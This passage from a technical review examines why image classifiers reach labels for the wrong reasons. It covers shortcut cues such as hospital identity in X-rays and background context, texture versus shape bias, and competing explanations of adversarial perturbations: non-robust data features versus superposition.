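| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network did on new images from those hospitals. On images from Indiana, it scored lower with every unequal split than with equal rates. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, the gap between the two sets of scores appears whichever training hospital has more cases and vanishes when the rates are equal, which is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

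The original network still relied partly on the lungs, not only on which hospital an image came from. On images from Indiana, this network, which was trained on both hospitals, did at least as well as networks trained on only one of them, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

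### Texture and shape

A network can also give too much weight to one aspect of the object itself. Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant, unlike the grass that often appears with a cow, but a network that relies only on skin will make mistakes that people would not.

In 2019, a team led by Robert Geirhos reported that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People tended to classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. The 1,280 pictures from this experiment became the standard test of whether networks rely on shape or texture.

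*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in that test. The pictures that supplied the textures also contributed colours and pieces of outline. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so texture cues took up more of the picture than shape cues. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

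They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too, while leaving most of the texture as it was. For texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves edges. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for people and for three of the networks:

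| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy in the 6 by 6 shuffle. A network that relied mainly on texture should have coped well, so the loss suggests that this one relied on small pieces of shape. The other ResNet50 has the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. The subject matter also makes a difference. Networks trained on satellite pictures depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended much more on colour.

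Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes only texture. Shuffling also adds edges between the tiles, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Modern training often includes alterations that resemble shuffling, which could have prepared the newer networks for the test.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the 2019 pictures are unreliable. When they asked people to name the texture in them, agreement was 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to the test's score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%.

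They criticise Burgert and colleagues for using ratios as well, and for not fully accounting for fine texture. The complaint about ratios seems less serious there, because all the networks in that study started with at least 86% accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

Kim and colleagues use separate pictures for shape and texture in their own benchmark. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised, on average, 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This difference doesn't re-establish the 2019 claim, because the shapes came from objects such as clocks and hourglasses, while the textures came from others, such as strawberries and brain coral, and may have been easier to recognise. On the present evidence, older networks depended heavily on small pieces of the picture, but a built-in preference for texture looks doubtful.

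### Companions in newer models

Newer models still rely on features that usually accompany an object, even though they learn from far more pictures and many also learn from text. In *SpurLens*, Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. GPT-4o-mini recognised the everyday objects of the COCO dataset 88.0% of the time on average when the accompanying feature was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The feature also made the model 26 times as likely to report an object that wasn't there.

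These figures are for the most influential companion the researchers found for each object, starting from 32 suggestions, so a typical companion will have a smaller effect. The newest of the five models, Qwen-3.5-9B, is from 2026 and fairly small, and the largest current models may do better. Warning a model about the companion in its instructions made little difference. The researchers found the same bias in the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers, before any language is involved, which may explain why.

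The problem that Zech and colleagues found has persisted since 2018. Bender and colleagues cite studies of large models for pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. These models systematically encoded differences between scanners and between laboratories' methods of preparing samples, which made their diagnoses much less accurate.

### Following a cue through the layers

Removing an accompanying cue from a picture can show that the label depended on it, but not where in the network that dependence lies. Wang and Lu studied this by running the same network on each picture with and without the cue. Many of their pictures came from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. They kept only cues whose removal clearly lowered the logit of the original label.

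At each layer, the researchers replaced the responses at the cue's location in the run with the cue with those from the run without it. This works in most networks because each response in a layer corresponds to a particular part of the picture. If the cue is the water, they replace the responses at the positions that show water and leave those at the positions that show the bird.

They computed two scores for each layer. Locality measures how much of the difference between the two original runs is still at the cue's location:

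locality = difference at the cue's location / total difference

The difference at each position is the length of the vector between the two sets of responses, and the total adds these up over all positions. Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect on the label the replacement undoes:

withdrawability = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_removed)

Here z is the label's logit for the original picture, z_removed is its logit for the picture without the cue, and z_replaced is its logit after the replacement inside the network. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the logit from 8 to 5.3, withdrawability is 2.7/3, or 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.1.

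Both scores tend to fall with depth because the layers mix information from different parts of the image. In a convolutional network, each position takes its input from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so the water's influence spreads a little further with each layer. In a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, any patch can draw on any other at every layer. After enough layers, the positions that show the bird also carry information about the water, and overwriting the water's positions doesn't remove it.

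The scores need not fall together. A difference outside the cue's location lowers locality even if later layers don't use it, while withdrawability depends only on the effect on the logit. Wang and Lu found that locality fell first in 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and the network. Withdrawability later fell below a threshold and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases. They call this "lock-in", and its median starting point was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

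Some loss of withdrawability is inevitable in the many vision transformers that compute the label from a single global response, which belongs to no part of the picture. Wang and Lu never overwrite that response, so their replacement must fail at the end of such a network. Their contribution is to show how early the failure begins. The Waterbirds result for the convolutional network also helps locate the cue's influence, because the cue there is the whole background. When overwriting everything except the bird's positions no longer changes the label much, the water's influence must be in the positions that show the bird.

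After lock-in, a change at the cue's original location no longer undoes its effect, though other changes may. Wang and Lu therefore built a correction that acts earlier. A small added network chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the responses at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would have been without the cue. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The method requires the cue's location to be known, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

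The spread of information also makes some heat maps harder to interpret. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses the responses in a late layer to highlight the parts of a picture that support a label. If those responses combine information from the bird and the water, the map could highlight the bird even when much of the evidence came from the water.

### When the cause is something missing

A heat map has a more basic limitation if the label came from something that isn't in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures alone. The network learned to treat the square as the sign of a sheep, and it often labelled sheep without the square as cows. When Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM to one of these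 mistakes, it mostly highlighted the sheep.

A small example makes the reason clear. Let w be 1 if the picture contains a woolly animal and p be 1 if it contains the red square, and let the score for "sheep" over "cow" be

s = w + 6p − 3.

A sheep with the square scores 4, and a sheep without it scores −2, so the classifier labels the second picture "cow" with a confidence of 0.88. In that picture, the wool adds 1 in favour of "sheep", the missing square adds 6 × 0, and the constant −3 makes the total negative. The constant therefore causes the "cow" label, but it has no location in the picture. A heat map can't show this cause because it divides the score only among things that are in the picture. Bender and colleagues list this as a general weakness of such maps.

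Pasting a red square into the test picture would show whether the square affects the label, but only someone who already suspected the square would try this. Bacha and George looked in the training data instead. For each training picture, they computed how training on it would change the network's weights, and compared this with the change from training on the test picture. They then computed which pixels of the training picture affected that comparison the most. The most influential pictures were of sheep with red squares, and the most important pixels were largely in the squares.

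In a follow-up with dogs, ships and cars, the researchers put a coloured square on a varying share of the training pictures of dogs, from none to all. As the share rose, the network increasingly labelled ships with a square as dogs, and more of the pixels that the method marked as important fell in the square. The network still recognised dogs without a square until nearly all the training dogs had one. A network can therefore mislabel other objects that appear with a companion feature well before it fails to recognise the original object without that feature. Both experiments used an artificial square, and a natural companion such as grass may be harder to pick out in a map of the training pictures.

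Zech and colleagues describe how a network trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays could learn to detect chest tubes instead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with the condition also show the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. In an emergency department, the network might then miss the collapse in the patients who most need treatment, because they don't have a tube yet.

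### When context is good evidence

Grass can be evidence of a cow, and people rely on context too. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge this, so they count a feature as harmful only if it produces the label without the object. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their expected surroundings. But when the surroundings were missing, people's answers changed much less than networks' did.

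The weight given to the context therefore matters. Under the toy rule s = 4.5m + 1.5a − 2, an arm raises the confidence in "dumbbell" from 0.12 to 0.38. That helps when the metal is hard to make out, but an arm alone is not enough for the label. The feeder had far more influence, since it produced "hummingbird" even with a bee in plain view.

The right weight also depends on where people use the classifier. In ImageNet's training pictures, this kind of feeder appears only with the label "hummingbird", so a confidence near 1 was reasonable based on those pictures. If one in five photographs of feeders elsewhere includes a hummingbird, a feeder alone justifies a confidence of only 0.2.

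Removing context can also lower accuracy. When Wang and Lu removed the cue from the picture, accuracy on pictures where the companion matched the label fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 98.3% to 90.7% on UrbanCars. Some of that drop may come from the editing, since their correction inside the network lowered the same figures only to 97.2% and 96.5%. This suggests that a correction can remove most of a network's reliance on the companion with little loss of accuracy where the companion would have helped.

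Chest tubes are harder to defend as useful context. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with them, so a network that relied on the tubes might pass tests at many hospitals. It would still be of little use, because it would be best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The hospital cue in the pneumonia study raises a related problem. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows that pneumonia is common among the patients there. If the network raises its estimate for the same reason, and the doctor takes that as a sign of something in the lungs, the doctor counts the same fact twice.

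## Small perturbations: real patterns in the data or interference in the network

A bird feeder is easy to spot once someone suspects that it caused the label "hummingbird", but the perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" looks like noise even when amplified.

Researchers have two main explanations for why the noise leads to the label "gibbon". One is that the noise contains patterns that are correlated with gibbons in photographs, which networks can detect and people can't. The other is that the network stores more features than its layers have room for, so the features overlap, and many tiny changes to unrelated features add up to a false "gibbon" label.

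If small perturbations work through real patterns in the data, the score behind a correct "panda" label may come partly from patterns no one can see, even in an ordinary picture. If they work through interference in the network, the overlaps that cause it do little harm on ordinary pictures, and the label has this kind of wrong cause mainly when someone has altered the image.

The standard attack in this research is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It raises the score of a chosen class by adjusting the pixels in many small steps. After each step, it trims the total change to keep it within a fixed limit. With a limit of 8/255, no colour value can move by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some versions limit the overall length of the change instead, so if one pixel changes a lot, the others can change less.

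### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the first explanation precise. They take two classes, with y = 1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature f can be any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. It is useful if, for some positive ρ,

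average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if, for some positive γ,

average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) that any allowed change δ can produce] ≥ γ.

The attacker picks δ separately for each picture. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose y is 1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons. A feature that responds to black eye patches might have an average y · f(x) of 0.9. If the attacker can lower this by only 0.2, it still averages 0.7 under attack. A feature that responds to a faint pattern in the fur might average 0.6. If the attacker can lower this by 1.5, it averages −0.9 under attack and points to the wrong animal.

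Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using the pattern in the fur, since the pattern also helps lower the loss. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, instead computes the loss on perturbed versions of the training pictures. The perturbations reverse the pattern, so using it does little to lower the loss.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain anything useful by training a network on pictures in which only the perturbations could help it. They began with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class and perturbed the picture until the network assigned it to that class. They then replaced the true label with the target, so a picture that looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". Finally, they trained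 a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They did this in two ways, and repeated both on a reduced version of ImageNet. In one, they chose each target at random. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so that every cat became a "deer" and every deer became a "dog". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

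| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is lower but more striking. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label, but an attack may leave faint traces of the target that a person could in principle recognise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such traces account for a small part of the accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible content consistently goes with the wrong label, so a network that learned what a person would learn from these pictures would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero.

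Others have repeated the experiment and found smaller effects. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Nakkiran got 33.2% with fixed targets when he limited the overall length of the change, and 23.7% when he limited the change to each colour value. In the second case, the new network gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, on 40.4% of the clean photographs, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. The perturbations therefore carry usable information about the target class, but how much a new network learns from it depends on the attack.

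The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on the same information. A network can learn from faint patterns when nothing else helps, but still get most of its correct answers from eye patches and ears when those features are also useful.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, making pictures that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. If fragile patterns in the data were the whole problem, ordinary training on these pictures should produce a robust network. It produced some robustness, but Crawford and colleagues found only a limited amount. With a budget of 3/255, their version of such a network classified 42.2% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. With a budget of 8/255, their network classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially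 trained one.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had found non-robust features again in pictures that were supposed to lack them. They explain that robust features can be built from many non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had made a similar argument in 2021, describing small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise. For example, a panda's fur may have texture too fine to notice. That texture is part of what the label "panda" names, even though an attacker can copy it onto a gibbon, so not every non-robust feature is misattributed.

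### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built his exceptions with an attack designed to make one network misclassify an image while ten others, trained in the same way from different random weights, still classified it correctly. The resulting perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD with the same budget fooled new networks 52.1% of the time.

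He then ran the relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new network labelled only 2.5% of clean photographs correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label. It had learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture when the pixels were altered by 0.01. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

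Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations use real patterns. As long as some do, fixing those that don't will not solve the problem.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they measured how much the change to the picture shifted the responses of four other networks, trained from different random weights. They divided this shift by the typical difference in responses between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the change affected the other networks much as a real change of object would, while a score near 0 means that it hardly affected them. Crawford and colleagues call the cases near 0 adversarial bugs.

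On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the smallest changes that work are often specific to one network, while larger ones mostly affect other networks too.

The two kinds also respond differently to image changes and training methods. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour shift, pictures from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the right label 85.7% of the time. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work when changed slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not increase the size of the change needed to affect several networks at once. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled that size and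 also protected against small bugs.

### Patterns that only some networks can use

A pattern that helps predict labels may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should help networks trained in different ways. They used networks trained with labels to make two sets of pictures, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set by four methods. One method used labels. In the other three, networks learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise.

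To compare the training methods, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every method. The non-robust features did well when networks were trained with labels, but kept only 30.7% of the original accuracy under the worst of the other methods.

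Perturbations made for a network trained on labels often fooled networks of a different design that were also trained on labels, but seldom fooled a network of the same design trained by another method. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one way of training. They compare them to planted patterns, which can also predict a label perfectly without carrying any other information about the picture.

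This is good evidence that the patterns are not part of a general description of the objects. It is weaker evidence against Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label. The other methods also do less to encourage learning faint patterns. A network that fills in hidden patches reduces its error mostly by predicting large, visible structure, because faint patterns barely change the pixels and so contribute little to the error.

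### How overlapping features produce a false one

The second explanation is based on the network's limited space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Overlap in the final layer is common in ordinary classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes the scores of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a response with 512 dimensions.

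Suppose every feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and a strength a_i in the current picture. The layer's response h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + …

To read off feature j, the next layer takes the weighted sum of h along v_j. The overlap of two directions is the weighted sum of one along the other. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reading for feature j is therefore

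reading = a_j + sum over the other features of (a_i × overlap of i with j).

The second part is interference. If an attacker changes each of the other features by a small amount, then

false activation of j = sum of (nudge to i × overlap of i with j).

On ordinary pictures, interference is usually small because most features are absent. A photograph might contain three features of strength 1 whose overlaps with "gibbon" are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Together they add 0.1 to the reading for "gibbon". The network can remove this by subtracting a threshold, say 0.5, and setting any negative result to zero.

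Now suppose "gibbon" has 100 neighbours that each overlap with it by 0.1, and the attacker nudges every one of them by 0.1. Each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, far below the threshold, but together they contribute 1.0, which is twice the threshold. The network then responds as if a gibbon were there, though the attacker added only a slight trace of 100 other things.

Random noise would not do this, because about half of the nudges would go the wrong way and the contributions would mostly cancel. With 100 contributions of 0.01 and random signs, the total is typically about 0.1, and the chance of reaching 0.5 is less than one in a million. If the features did not overlap, an attacker who could move each one by only 0.1 could raise "gibbon" by only 0.1.

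Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use this to explain why perturbations look like noise. The features an attacker changes can be unrelated to one another and to the target, except that their directions overlap. The attacker can also repeat the process at each layer, because the false features of one layer become the input to the next.

### Changing the overlap in toy networks

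Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a small network trained to compress the strengths of 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. They controlled superposition indirectly, by varying how often each feature occurred. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with input changes 10% as long as the average input.

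The more features a network had packed into each dimension, the more an attack damaged its output. The damage dipped once, where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In that arrangement, each feature overlaps strongly with one other and hardly at all with the rest, so an attacker has fewer overlapping features to exploit.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect, of robustness on superposition. When they trained the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the networks became more robust and packed in fewer features. In the first test, the networks had differed in their data as well as in their superposition. The second test helps address this weakness, because superposition changed while the features occurred as often as before. Many of these networks were more robust than their lower superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement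 of the overlaps matters as well as their amount.

In ResNet18, a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They compared an ordinary version with adversarially trained ones. To measure superposition indirectly, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's response from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the responses of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these versions have less superposition, and write that they know of no other change that would make the rebuilding more accurate.

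Even if robust networks have less superposition, that may not be why they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues would expect adversarial training to discard non-robust features, which would leave the network with fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. It reports that the features that adversarial training removed had more interference on average than those it kept, and that many of the remaining features formed opposite pairs. The ResNet18 result fits both this explanation and the one in which less superposition makes networks robust.

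Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that it reduced the number of features when the task was complex and the network had limited capacity. On simple tasks with ample capacity, networks became robust by using more features.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many features clean and attacked pictures activated. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean pictures activated 126 features on average, and pictures altered by PGD activated 351. We would expect this increase if the attack works by nudging many features at once. But pictures altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

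### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. In the simplest version, the input has one number for each class, and the right label is the class with the largest number. The network has to compress these numbers into fewer dimensions before it computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the same class still has the largest number.

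Let v_i be the direction in which input i moves the squeezed response, and let w_current and w_target be the directions from which the network reads the scores of the two classes. For a fixed length of change, the most effective attack changes each input in proportion to

v_i · (w_target − w_current).

The attack would change only the inputs for the two classes concerned if directions were at right angles, but when directions overlap, it also changes inputs for unrelated classes. PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

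This agreement would be close with or without superposition. The toy network consists of two linear steps, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD works by following gradients.

The tests that varied the overlap between classes are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily easier to fool. When one class was forced to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its input. Since the data contained no fragile pattern, interference must be enough to make a network vulnerable.

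Stevinson and colleagues found similar signs in vision transformers trained on photographs. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. The predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions.

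Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes at the end of the network cannot be the only weakness. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but Stevinson and colleagues could measure only the class directions reliably. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The strongest compression also reduced the network's accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, although they saw the same increase in overlap in a different network whose accuracy fell less.

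Features can be crowded even in a wide layer. In another test, the transformer had 384 dimensions for ten classes, but a common training penalty on large weights left most of them almost unused. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations overlap more than their titles suggest, partly because the definition of a non-robust feature is broad. Any function of the picture can be a feature, including the score of a whole classifier. If the classifier is usually right but easy to fool, its score is a useful, non-robust feature, whether the fragility comes from patterns in photographs or from interference in the network.

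Nakkiran makes a similar objection, calling the definition vacuous because for any robust feature, one can define another that gives the same value on every natural picture and different values on perturbed ones. Goh (2019) constructs examples in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one to combine into a "useful, non-robust" feature. They reply that their experiment shows more than the definition requires, because if the attacks had changed only the useless part, the new networks would have learned nothing that helped with clean photographs.

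The relabelling experiment is therefore the main obstacle to an explanation based on interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. For the cat pictures that the attack made the first network label "deer", the perturbation would consist of traces of many features that overlap with "deer" in that network. If the new network arranges its features in a similar way, the same traces move its response in its own deer direction. Training it to label these pictures "deer" then gives weight to that direction. A real deer moves the response much further in the same direction, so the new network labels it correctly and need not have learned any faint pattern that occurs in photographs of deer.

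Part of this has support, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights arranged their classes in similar ways when the data had a strong structure. The rest is a conjecture that Gorton and Lewis did not test. It also doesn't explain how the new network, which starts with random weights, would form a deer direction from pictures in which the visible deer are labelled "dog".

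Several other findings fit both views. Nakkiran's perturbations could contain no real patterns or could exploit overlaps that only one network has. Networks trained without labels could ignore patterns that help only with labels or could arrange their features differently. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, from 94.1% to 87.8% in Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The network could be losing useful patterns or the extra capacity that superposition provides.

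The scores that Crawford and colleagues used to separate bugs from real patterns don't settle the question either. Using them this way assumes that a perturbation which affects several networks must have changed something in the data that all of them use, but networks can also share a pattern of interference. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, 5% of attacks transferred to another network when the inputs varied independently. When the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed order, the networks arranged their classes almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred, even though the right answer depended on the inputs in the same way in both cases.

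The two explanations predict different effects from giving a network more room to store patterns. If fragility comes from the patterns in the data, a network with more room should still learn them and remain vulnerable. If it comes from overlap between stored patterns, the same pattern could be fragile in one network but safe in another that stores it at right angles to the others. The toy results support the overlap explanation, but the toy data had no fragile patterns, so the results show only that interference can cause fragility by itself.

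For photographs, the decisive experiment would reduce the overlap in a trained classifier without changing its size or accuracy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists this as an unresolved problem and notes that adding dimensions changes a network's capacity as well as its overlaps. There is good evidence that real classifiers can learn from faint patterns and that interference can fool small ones, but it is not known how much each contributes to an ordinary attack on an ordinary classifier.

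### Robust classifiers and their backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases reliance on backgrounds. This suggests that adversarial perturbations and shortcuts have different sources, since otherwise a fix for one should help with the other.

The first model studied predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The most damage an attacker can do to the prediction is the attacker's budget multiplied by a measure of the size of the weights. If the features for a dumbbell's metal and for the arm always have the same value, a model can put a weight of 1 on the metal, or 0.5 on each, and make the same predictions. When the budget limits the length of the whole change to the features, the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares,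 which is 1 for the metal alone and 0.71 for the even split. Relying partly on the arm reduces the damage by 29%, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features.

If the budget limits the change to each feature separately, the attacker can change both at full strength. The effect of the attack then depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 either way, so using the arm offers no advantage. The arm does help if it is a stronger signal. If a is always three times m, a weight of one third on the arm alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift the output only a third as far. A model trained to resist attacks would then do best to ignore the metal.

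Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten trained with a limit on the total length of the perturbation and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel value. On ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, they compared accuracy when the new background came from a picture of the same class and when it came from a random class. An ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while a ResNet50 trained against the largest length-limited attacks lost 18.9%. The gap was larger than in the ordinary counterpart for nine of the ten networks trained with a length limit and five of the ten trained with a pixel limit. On Waterbirds, it was larger for all ten networks in the first group and six in the second.

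The networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at home, than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. They did about as well as expected on ImageNet pictures with added noise or blur, where the usual background remains. This suggests that the shortfall on ObjectNet came from the missing context rather than from a general weakness with unfamiliar pictures. But ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles, which may explain part of the shortfall.

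A shortcut can even make a classifier harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave the pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and those in the other five a slight green one, with some exceptions, and kept the tints in the test pictures. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on pictures that weren't attacked.

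Adversarial training penalises features that a small change can reverse, whether or not they belong to the labelled object. Reversing a whole background takes a large change, so a network can rely heavily on the background and still resist small perturbations. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for shortcuts in an adversarially trained network and found that it still used bird feeders as evidence for "hummingbird".

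## Inputs that reach a label by another route through the network

A classifier can give the label "gibbon" to both a perturbed image of a panda and an image of a gibbon, but it may reach that label by different causal routes. A causal route is the chain of internal responses through which a pattern in the image changes the output. Many different responses in the early layers can lead to the same logits, so the label alone isn't enough to identify the route.

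### Comparing responses layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured whether a suspect image reaches its label by a different route. They compared the network's responses to the image with its responses to ordinary photographs of the same class, one layer at a time. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's units by response strength for each image and then correlates the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because only the ranks count, stronger responses across the whole layer don't by themselves lower the correlation.

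The raw correlation is hard to interpret. Two photographs of cats never produce identical responses, and a cat and an airplane may both have blue sky behind them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put the result on a scale between two baselines:

scaled similarity = (suspect and class − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

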